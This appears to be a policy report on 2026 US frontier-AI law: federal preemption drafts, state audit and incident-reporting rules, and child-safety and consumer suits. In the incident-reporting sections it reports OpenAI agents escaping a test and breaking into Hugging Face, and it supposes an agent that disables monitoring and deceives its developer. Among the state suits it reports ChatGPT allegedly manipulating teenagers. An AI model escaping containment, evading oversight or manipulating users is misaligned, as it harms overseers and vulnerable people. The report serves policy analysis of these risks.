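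Congress could extend preemption past its expiry date, as it did with the 1998 ban on new state taxes on internet access. That ban was set to last three years, but Congress extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. AI companies would have the same incentive to ask for an extension, and by 2029 they could argue that they had built their compliance systems around a single national rule. But opponents would be in a stronger position than they are now, because preemption would end if Congress did nothing.

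If preemption began at once, a state audit law could become unenforceable months before the first federal audit. The government would first have to write rules and license auditors, and developers would have up to a year to hire one. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal rule was working.

### Where the draft and the governors agree

The House draft and the governors' proposal draw roughly the same main line, between developing AI and using it. Both also call for outside reviews and reports of serious incidents. The revenue thresholds, whatever their flaws, serve the governors' principle that rules should not keep smaller companies out of the market.

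The draft also meets part of the test in the governors' Principles of Federalism. An express clause in an Act of Congress would preempt state law for a limited time. Unlike the moratorium, the draft would let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard and choose to receive the companies' incident reports and audits.

### Where they part

The clearest disagreement is over stricter state standards, which the governors want Congress to preserve. New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. The federal draft gives 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and would stop Illinois from enforcing its own deadline. Both states also allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, while the draft caps penalties for a continuing violation at $1 million a day. The draft would be stronger in other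 respects, since no state has a licensing system for auditors like the one it proposes. Under the governors' test, Congress could add that system and leave the states' 72-hour deadlines in place.

State enforcement would also be limited because the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner. An administration that wanted to protect a company could then file a weak case and settle it cheaply. This would undermine the benefit that Trahan's office sees in having several enforcers, which is that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". Congress could keep that benefit by letting a state continue its suit, or at least give the state a say in any settlement.

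The draft would also preempt state laws that fall outside the national risks the governors assign to Washington. It would displace every state law specifically about model development, including California's law on training data, which has little to do with catastrophe or national security. A governor who divides responsibility by the scope of the harm would want to keep such laws, while one who divides it strictly between development and use could give them up.

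The two plans largely agree in principle on helping workers but differ in how much they would do. Stanciuc reports that the governors want help for workers facing disruption. The draft would require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, and would fund better forecasts of which jobs are at risk. It would require only a study, due within 12 months, of direct assistance to displaced workers.

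### Reactions to the draft

Few organised groups liked the whole draft. Bullock attributes this to a compromise in which Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, accepted binding rules for developers, and Trahan, who had wanted more oversight, accepted preemption. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to such a trade.

Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants issued a joint "hard no" to the bill, calling it "a giveaway to the AI industry" at workers' expense. They are right that it would block some state laws, but Trahan's office says general labour and workplace protections would remain. The unions have a stronger case where a state tries to protect workers by placing duties on the companies that train the models employers use.

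Safety groups mostly objected to the preemption of state laws rather than to the federal rules. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". That week, his group had begun running ads in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and supported outside audits, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That is a fair test, and the draft meets it more easily on frontier safety than on training data or watermarks.

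Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project went further, arguing that the draft trades away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". That is too harsh, because the draft expressly preserves many of those laws and, in Bullock's judgment, contains the most serious federal safety duties for frontier developers that anyone in Congress had proposed. But it offers no new child safety rules, so if courts read the clause broadly enough to displace state chatbot laws, families would get nothing in return for losing them.

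NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, had the opposite complaint. It warned that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets, even though many companies want preemption so that they can avoid complying with differing state laws, which critics call a patchwork. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the rules would have much effect unless the government also hired people to enforce them.

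Both parties were divided over the draft. Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California backed it, though Peters called it only "an encouraging first step". The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Among Republicans, Erin Houchin of Indiana said the bill would keep America from "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Her statement was released with *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Chip Roy of Texas, one of the party's most conservative members, called preemption a "non-starter". The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

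Bullock calls the draft the best federal plan for frontier safety so far but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He would support a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

### The voluntary accord of autumn 2026

While the House worked on binding rules, the president dealt with the companies directly through the accord that Moore criticised in October. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It is separate from the June order on sharing models with the government, which is also voluntary.

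The accord does not limit the states' authority, because a promise between a president and some companies cannot preempt a state law. Illinois can still require an audit from a company that has already agreed to an outside review. A state might even help enforce the accord. If a company publicly promised an outside review and then skipped it, the state's attorney general could perhaps sue it for deceiving customers, under the same consumer protection law that covers false advertising.

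The accord's main effect on the states is likely to be political. Companies can cite their promises as evidence that laws are unnecessary, and the president can offer the accord as his alternative to legislation. That argument will be stronger if the accord works well. But a voluntary accord is weakest when a company has most to gain from breaking it, for instance when a review would delay an important release and a rival is a few weeks behind.

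### Congress from July to December 2026

On 23 July the sponsors introduced part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill covers audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Its stated purpose is federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and the June draft's safety rules also covered both stages.

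Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* describes uniform national standards intended to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation had called preemption a generational mistake in June, but its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) welcomed the bill as an improvement while still asking for major changes.

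Splitting the draft makes it easier for members to support safety rules without accepting the rest of a 269-page package. It also puts the original bargain at risk, because if preemption and the federal duties that justify it ended up in different bills, Congress could pass one without the other.

The bills moved slowly through Congress. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to the legislative tracking page *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills between the start of the summer and 17 September, but that none had reached the House floor. According to Charles, major parts of the Great American AI Act were still waiting for a House floor vote in November.

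Obernolte's hope of passing a bill before the end of the year therefore required the House and the Senate to pass the same text, and Trump to sign it, within about six weeks. Attaching it to a bill that Congress had to pass anyway would be quicker, but supporters of preemption had tried that with the defence bill a year before. On 7 December, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) still described a federal standard as a possible result of the midterm elections, and expected the patchwork of state laws to continue after them.

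### What the new majority may do

When Democrats take over both houses in January, they will be able to set the agenda, call witnesses and demand documents from AI companies. WilmerHale expects AI to top that agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Hearings are likely to come first because they don't need the president's agreement. Passing a law will be harder. "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy," published in the newsletter Transformer in November 2026, says strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

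The change of control also alters the bargain between the two sponsors. In 2026 Trahan needed Obernolte to get safety rules through a Republican House. He will be in the minority in 2027, and she or another Democrat could introduce a bill with stronger duties and no preemption. That bill might well pass the House, but Democrats may still have to accept some preemption at the end of negotiations to get Trump's signature.

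Bullock suggests a narrower trade, in which Congress would override state laws on catastrophic risk only where it replaced them with an equivalent federal duty. He thinks most of the AI safety community, along with child safety advocates and others who oppose the draft, would then support it or at least stop fighting it. State chatbot laws would stay in force while Congress considered child safety separately. At least five major chatbot bills were already before Congress in June.

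Such a trade would also suit the governors better than the June draft, since it would leave states their laws on children, workers and consumers and give Washington the risks the governors want it to handle. It would still fail one of their conditions for preemption unless Congress let states exceed the federal standard. Otherwise Illinois, for example, would have to give up its 72-hour deadline for incident reports or persuade Congress to adopt it nationwide.

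## Independent reviews of advanced models and reports of serious incidents

The governors' requests for independent safety reviews and for reports of serious safety incidents and security breaches apply directly to the companies that build the most advanced models. Stanciuc, who cites Bloomberg for the reviews, does not report which level of government would run the reviews or receive the reports. The governors' division of roles suggests that Washington would run the reviews, because much of the reviewing would take place while a company is developing a model. Incident reports could go to both levels, since an AI agent that hacks a company in Indiana would concern both the state and the federal government.

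A social media post that Charles reproduces describes the reviews as "independent evaluations or audits". Evaluations and audits are different, so a law that required one would not necessarily provide the other.

### Tests, evaluations, audits and licences

A developer can test its own model with access nobody else has, including to unreleased versions and training records. Its engineers might discover, for example, that an AI agent can break out of its test environment. But the developer chooses what to test for and how much to publish. A member of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, complains in an opinion article that the state laws on frontier models leave developers "grading their own homework" (Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*).

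In an outside evaluation, someone other than the developer tests the model, so the developer does not control the result. But the evaluator can only find what the tests look for. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 300 times and it never breaks out. If the runs are independent and resemble ordinary use, the evaluator can be about 95 percent confident that the agent breaks out less than 1 percent of the time, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 5 percent. A rate below 1 percent may still be too high. An agent that breaks out in 0.5 percent of runs has a 22 percent chance of passing this test, and it would break out about 500 times in 100,000 runs.

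An audit of procedures examines the company rather than the model. If a developer's safety plan promises to run hacking tests only on computers with no internet connection, an auditor can check the records to see whether engineers used connected ones. The auditor would not learn how often the agent being tested escapes, and would have no grounds to object to connected computers if the plan had never mentioned them.

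The idea of auditing AI companies comes partly from finance. In 2024 Alan Davidson, then head of the federal telecommunications agency, called for independent audits of the riskiest AI systems and compared them to the financial audits of public companies, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). AI auditors do not yet have anything comparable to the broadly accepted accounting principles that financial auditors use.

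Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission before releasing a model, or even before training one. The agency learns only what it asks about, but it can refuse permission. No state requires a license for frontier models, although part of the Illinois law looks similar. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop or deploy a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This is registration rather than licensing, because the statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the state does not have to judge the model before accepting the statement. President Trump's June 2026 order on security assessments before release is not licensing either, because the assessments are voluntary.

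### The rules in force and the rules proposed

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that advised the state, based its principles on "trust but verify". It recommended outside evaluations and an incident reporting system, as MultiState notes. California's SB 53, passed later that year, requires incident reports but not outside reviews. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators have since amended to be closer to California's law, also requires only incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits.

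All three state laws and both federal proposals define a frontier model by the same amount of training computation, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and place heavier duties on larger developers. The table describes them as of early December 2026. Each state law and the June draft shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

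| Rule | Status | Who counts as a large developer | Outside review | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Annual revenue above $500 million | None required | Within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Annual revenue above $500 million | None required | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Yearly audit | Within 72 hours |
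| Great American AI Act draft | Not law | Annual revenue above $500 million | Audit every six months | Within 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law, pending in a House committee | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the very largest | Cover any loss of control of a model |

California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls this a "self-described policy commitment". A developer that rarely used outside experts could meet the requirement by saying so.

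The audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* checks a developer's procedures. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, and assess whether the staff responsible for safety have real authority. Because the law also requires a developer to follow its own safety plan, the auditor can catch a company that skipped a test it had promised. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

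This gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that commits to ten difficult tests can fail its audit by missing one, while a company with a vaguer plan might pass easily. Publishing the plans helps somewhat, because journalists and rival companies can compare them. Giving a public authority the power to set minimum standards for the plans would work better.

The penalties are also low for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million, and New York and Illinois can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The June draft's maximum of $1 million a day would hurt more if a violation lasted for months. The embarrassment of being sued by the attorney general would probably matter more to the company than the fine for a single late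 report.

### What the two federal bills add

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would require audits twice as often as Illinois, which is useful when developers release several models a year. According to AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, a guide for businesses that buy AI products, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors, who would have full access to a developer's records, staff and systems. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the draft's release soon after the Illinois legislature passed its bill was no coincidence. The column also reports that the draft would shield the auditors from liability. That would make them easier to recruit but would remove one reason for them to be careful.

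Under the FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced in July, an auditor would check each year whether a large developer was following its own safety plan. For a very large developer, a separate licensed "independent verification organization" would also judge whether the plan was good enough. This deals with the main weakness of the Illinois audit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* calls the bill the most promising legislative proposal so far on frontier risks, partly because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute.

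A very large developer is one that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. The yearly audit has a lower threshold, which would cover some companies that state law exempts. A start-up that had earned $200 million and spent $3 billion over three years would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argues that tying the duties to spending on AI spares smaller innovators. That argument is fair, since revenue alone is a poor guide to danger.

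The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let a new under secretary of commerce for AI security raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is a flaw because the under secretary would also have to take advances in efficiency into account, and those advances are a reason to lower the threshold for computation.

The standard for judging a safety plan is also debatable. The verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm would be $100 billion, so the model would pass. Many people would refuse that bet, especially if the benefits went mostly to the company and its customers while everyone shared the risk.

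The *Washington Examiner* article compares independent verification to a "crash test". The comparison is generous, at least for the FRONTIER Act. To get a licence, a verifier would have to propose benchmarks and methods, which could include tests of the model. But the bill would require it to assess the developer's safety plan, its governance, and how it monitors and reduces risks. A verifier could do much of that from documents and interviews.

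Both federal proposals would license reviewers, but neither would require a licence for a model. The FRONTIER Act would still let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary on the legislative tracking site BillTrack50.

According to the same summary, the bill would preempt state laws that place new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but preserve state authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors. This preemption is narrower than the June draft's ban on all state laws that specifically regulate model development, and closer to what the governors want. It would still conflict with their demand that states be free to set stricter standards.

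### An agent leaves its test environment

Common Dreams reported that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Suppose something similar happens in December 2026 at a Californian developer with $10 billion in annual revenue. Its agent escapes the test environment and copies the test's answers from another company's server, but nobody is hurt. Suppose also that training the model took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because otherwise none of these laws would require a report.

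Of the three state laws, only California's is in force, and it would probably not require the developer to tell anyone about the theft of some test answers. All three laws require reports of "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The theft is also far below the level of catastrophic harm, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

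The answer could change if the agent had also disabled the developer's monitoring. A model's deception of its developer to subvert the developer's controls can be a reportable incident even if nobody is injured. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The test in this example measured hacking, so that exception probably would not apply. But the developer would be the first to decide whether the risk had materially increased, and would have an obvious interest in deciding that it had not. If the developer found the incident reportable, it would have 15 days to inform California's Office of Emergency Services.

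From January 2027, the same developer would also have to report an incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, and the report goes to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. In New York, the report goes to an office in the Department of Financial Services.

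| What the agent does | California | New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks into a company's server and hurts nobody | Probably no report | Probably no report | Counts as an incident |
| Also disables the developer's monitoring | Report within 15 days if catastrophic risk has materially increased | Report within 72 hours on the same condition | Counts as an incident |
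| Shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if others are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if others are in imminent danger | Counts as an incident |

The state laws have a worse gap in the period before a patient is harmed. Illinois's 24-hour rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If an agent is loose in a hospital's network but has not yet hurt anyone, there may be no such incident, and this law would then not require the developer to warn anybody. The developer would presumably call the hospital anyway, but a reporting law should not depend on developers choosing to do so.

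The FRONTIER Act would close the gap by counting any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not it injures anyone, but the act does not define "loss of control". A broad reading could include an agent that kept working for a minute after an engineer told it to stop, and officials could receive hundreds of trivial reports. Congress could reduce that problem by defining the term as any case in which a model gains access to a computer system that its developer did not authorize it to use. That definition would include the Hugging Face break-in and exclude most ordinary malfunctions.

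Officials might still learn of the escape in other ways. Illinois will let members of the public report incidents, so the hacked company could report the escape itself. Large developers must also give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. If the agent accessed customers' personal data, data breach laws might require the hacked company to notify those customers.

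No federal statute specifically requires a developer to report an escape like this one. The governors' request would fill that gap if they count such an escape as "serious". Most people probably would, but all three state legislatures left it out, so Congress should define the word. A report only tells officials that something has happened. The experts quoted in Common Dreams want a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, which would help officials find out why.

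### Objections to the reviews

**There are too few qualified auditors.** Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to meet the Illinois requirements in the short term. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a broader criticism of OpenAI's proposed federal framework. It argues that audits and evaluations of severe risks depend on prerequisites that the framework does not state, so the duties it lists would have to be carried out in a particular order.

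Auditors are in short supply, but few companies need an audit. AI Tool Briefing names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as developers that the June draft would cover. Even if there were three times as many, the Illinois law would create demand for only 12 audits a year. Illinois has also given auditors until 2028 to prepare, and Latham & Watkins suggests that firms with experience of cybersecurity audits could develop the expertise by then. Fathom hopes that the FRONTIER Act will create a competitive market of verifiers. Checking whether a company followed its plan is also much easier than judging whether the plan would prevent a catastrophe, so it makes sense to begin with compliance audits. The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of review, and reviews of whether the plans are adequate may well take longer to arrange than the Act's sponsors expect.

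**Developers would pay their own reviewers.** Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both forbid auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. Illinois also bars developers from making payment depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the most direct conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a more lenient one the next year. Competition among reviewers could make this worse if they win customers by being easy to satisfy. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities.

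Under the FRONTIER Act's partial remedy, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a strong reason to record any problems they find. But the penalty applies only after something has gone wrong, which may be too late for catastrophic risks. A stronger remedy would be for a public agency to assign the reviewers and bill the developers. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, so adding the auditors' fees would not be a big change.

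**Reviews could expose trade secrets and help attackers.** NetChoice raised the trade secret concern about the June draft. The security risk may be more serious, because a description of how a model escapes its controls could help someone make it happen again. The Illinois law lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises, limit their note-taking and keep information confidential. The state's freedom of information law will not cover incident reports or unredacted audits. Most compliance audits should not require copying a model's weights.

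Illinois may let developers withhold too much. They can remove trade secrets and security details from the audit report, even in the copy the attorney general receives. They must describe and justify what they remove, but the state has to rely largely on that description. According to the legislative analysis site PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to give the under secretary unredacted copies of their reports on new models. That is a better balance, because a few cleared officials could check whether a company was using secrecy to hide a failure.

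**Developers would have to report the same thing several times, but the burden seems modest so far.** The governors want to avoid duplicate rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three state laws share a core template, and Latham & Watkins expects developers to need only modest adjustments apart from the Illinois audit. An Illinois incident report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short plain statement, so a developer could write one version within 72 hours and send it to all three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". Lawmakers estimate that the laws cover roughly 40 percent of the market, according to Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois.

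Audits would be more expensive to duplicate, but Illinois lets a developer satisfy its law by complying with a federal one if the state finds the federal requirements on audits and incident reports substantially equivalent or stricter. The June draft would probably fail on incident reports because it allows 15 days, while Illinois allows 72 hours. If Congress adopted the shorter deadline and required equivalent audits, developers could follow one set of rules without any preemption. Other states could copy the clause, and it would suit the governors because a state could accept a good federal standard while keeping its own law as a fallback.

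Some developers accept outside audits in principle. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes yearly independent audits of procedures, overseen by a new body. Supporting such audits does not commit Google to letting outsiders decide whether its models are safe enough to release.

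## What states would keep: protecting consumers, workers and children

The governors want states to keep what Stanciuc calls the flexibility to protect people. States use that power to different degrees, even the four whose governors lead the council. Utah has several laws on chatbots and other uses of AI, and Maryland has a few narrow ones. Indiana and North Carolina have few AI laws of this kind for Congress to displace, so the proposal matters to them mostly for laws they might pass later.

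### The power to protect health, safety and welfare

The states' authority here comes from the police power, which covers health, safety and general welfare. A state legislature can therefore ban a practice simply because it thinks people would be better off without it, whereas Congress must base each statute on a power listed in the Constitution. State law must still respect constitutional rights such as free speech.

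States can use this power to pass statutes specifically about AI, or they can apply general laws, such as consumer protection law. The privacy group EPIC argues for using general laws in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*: "No law has an AI exemption." Utah's consumer law similarly bars a company from defending itself by arguing that generative AI, not an employee, made a misleading statement.

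Suppose a chatbot tells a teenager that it is a licensed therapist. Under a general consumer law, the state would have to persuade a court that the company had deceived its customers. If a statute required such chatbots to identify themselves as AI, the state would only have to show that the notice was missing. The specific statute is easier to enforce, and companies know in advance what it requires, but the general law can deal with harms that legislators did not foresee.

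The table shows AI-specific laws on these subjects in the four leading governors' states. It omits criminal laws on AI-generated sexual images, which most states have. Indiana extended its law on intimate images to computer-generated ones in 2024, according to a tracker from the law firm Orrick.

| State | Chatbots and children | Consumer transactions | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | No law on companion chatbots | Disclosure of AI, and rules for mental health chatbots | No law on hiring tools |
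| Maryland | No law on companion chatbots | Ban on AI-driven personal pricing in food shops | Consent before facial recognition in job interviews |
| Indiana | No law on companion chatbots | No general duty to disclose AI | No law on hiring tools |
| North Carolina | Apparently none | Apparently none | Apparently none |

North Carolina has an AI roadmap rather than statutes. Stein set up an AI council by executive order in September 2025, and on 1 July 2026 the council released the roadmap, with 17 goals under the headings "protect, prepare, and transform", according to EdNC's *New strategic roadmap from Gov. Stein’s AI Leadership Council* (2026). The roadmap does not bind companies, but the state has a strong general law against unfair and deceptive business practices, which allows customers who win in court to collect three times the damages.

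### Chatbot safeguards for children

California has one of the most detailed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Since January 2026, the state has required companies that offer them to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend on the attorney general alone.

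Utah's closest equivalent covers mental health chatbots for users of any age. It is one of three AI laws that took effect on 7 May 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A company must tell users that the chatbot is AI before they start, and it may not sell the health information they type in. The state's consumer protection division can fine the company up to $2,500 per violation. The law probably does not protect a teenager who confides in a chatbot that plays a girlfriend.

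Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, tried to fill that gap in 2026. His companion chatbot bill would have required hourly reminders to minors and crisis resources for users with suicidal thoughts (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). It would also have barred chatbots from producing content for minors that promoted self-harm, illegal activity or sexual behaviour. Fiefia cited a survey in which 72 percent of teenagers had used a companion chatbot. The House passed the bill 68 to 1, but the Senate did not pass it before the session ended, according to a legal tracker's page on *Utah*.

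A Maryland bill reached a Senate hearing in March but also failed to become law. The Maryland General Assembly's (2026) summary of the bill lists published safety procedures, extra measures for minors, limits on data collection and a complaints system.

Indiana has passed a law on social media rather than chatbots. From 1 January 2027, platforms will have to verify the age of anyone opening an account and get a parent's approval for users under 16 (Bergquist, 2026, *Gov. Braun seeks parents’ input on new social media law*). Those children's accounts cannot have autoplay, infinite scrolling or algorithmic content suggestions. The law also restricts direct messages to them, according to WIBC's *Indiana Governor Mike Braun Signs Bills to Protect Children Online*. Recommendation algorithms are often a form of AI, so a broadly worded federal ban on state AI laws could affect part of Indiana's.

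So none of the four states has a law on companion chatbots. If Congress barred states from going beyond federal child safety rules but exempted state laws already in force, California would keep its chatbot law, but the exemption wouldn't help the four governors. To regulate these chatbots, they need Congress to leave room for future laws.

### Cox's case for state child protection

Cox has made the clearest argument for leaving child safety to the states. In his February speech, he distinguished between a company developing a model to compete with China and one "selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". He said he would get involved in the second case and that the Supreme Court would back him, according to Nextgov. His argument depends on where the sale takes place and who is harmed, so it applies even if Utah has no expertise in training models.

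He has some support from the Supreme Court. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages, and a state could cite that ruling to defend a similar age check for sexual chatbots. Other restrictions would be harder to defend. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children because the games were protected speech. A company could make the same argument for a chatbot that discusses violence or flatters its users, although courts have not settled how far chatbot output counts as speech.

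Neither case would help Cox if Congress overrode state chatbot laws. His argument is best understood as a reason for Congress to leave those laws in place, and it is a good reason as long as Congress has not passed comparable protections.

Utah's experience also shows how hard it can be to separate child safety from AI development. Another of Fiefia's bills would have required chatbot developers to publish plans for protecting children and the public, and to report incidents. He said it would not regulate development or "micromanage algorithms". The White House opposed the bill in a letter, calling it "unfixable", and it stalled in the state House. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood some of the administration's concerns about states legislating on national security. According to Cabrera, parents who had lost children to online harms replied that the White House had offered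 no specific objections or amendments.

The parents had a point, because the administration could have asked Utah to delete the public safety provisions and keep those on children. The administration didn't explain its objection, so legislators didn't know what to fix. The federal government also stopped the bill with a letter, without preempting state law.

### Disclosure and pricing rules for consumers

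Utah's disclosure law is the oldest of its kind. Cox signed the first version in March 2024, and the state narrowed it a year later. A business that uses generative AI with customers must now disclose this if a customer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations, such as health care, must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as when AI gives medical advice. The maximum fine is again $2,500 per violation.

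This is a light duty. A customer who never suspects that the "agent" is software will not ask, and many people would not change their behaviour if they knew. But complying costs an honest business very little, so the duty is easy to defend under the governors' principle on proportionate safeguards.

Maryland's new pricing law goes further than requiring a notice. In 2026 the state became the first to ban food retailers from using AI to set personal prices. A shop's software might work out that a parent who always buys the same baby formula would pay $34 for a tin that others get for $30. Disclosure would not help that parent much if there were no other shop nearby. The ban would prevent the higher price, though it could also stop the shop from offering some customers lower prices, depending on how the state treats discounts.

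### The attorneys general's suits against OpenAI

The largest state actions against an AI company in 2026 did not use AI-specific laws. Florida filed the first on 1 June, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. The state relies on its general law against unfair and deceptive practices and claims that ChatGPT is a public nuisance. It wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting children's data without parental consent and from describing ChatGPT as safe.

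On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). None of the council's four states joined them.

The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to seem agreeable and compassionate so that users would trust it and keep talking. They say the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents or friends what they had told it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Under consumer law, the states claim that OpenAI misled people about how safe the product was and how well the company had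 tested it.

OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with stronger protections on subjects such as suicide, and the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. OpenAI also says that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) quotes Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media, who doubts that OpenAI knows which of its users are children. The average is also a weak defence on self-harm, since the users most at risk may be the few who talk to ChatGPT for hours.

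The states recently succeeded in cases that also relied on consumer protection law. In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. But 42 attorneys general had begun the litigation in 2023, so a child who was 13 then was about 16 when Meta agreed to the changes. The settlement also bound only Meta, which promptly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI is now likewise asking for rules that apply to the whole industry. Its request is self-interested but fair, and a statute would satisfy it better than a series of lawsuits.

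Two of the suing states show why a general law is useful in the meantime. The Iowa Legislature passed a chatbot act, *Senate File 2417* (2026), but it applies only from 1 July 2027. It provides for civil penalties and gives injured users no right to sue. The Idaho Legislature approved a Conversational AI Safety Act the same year, listed in its *2026 Legislation* (2026). Both states' attorneys general relied on older consumer laws in October.

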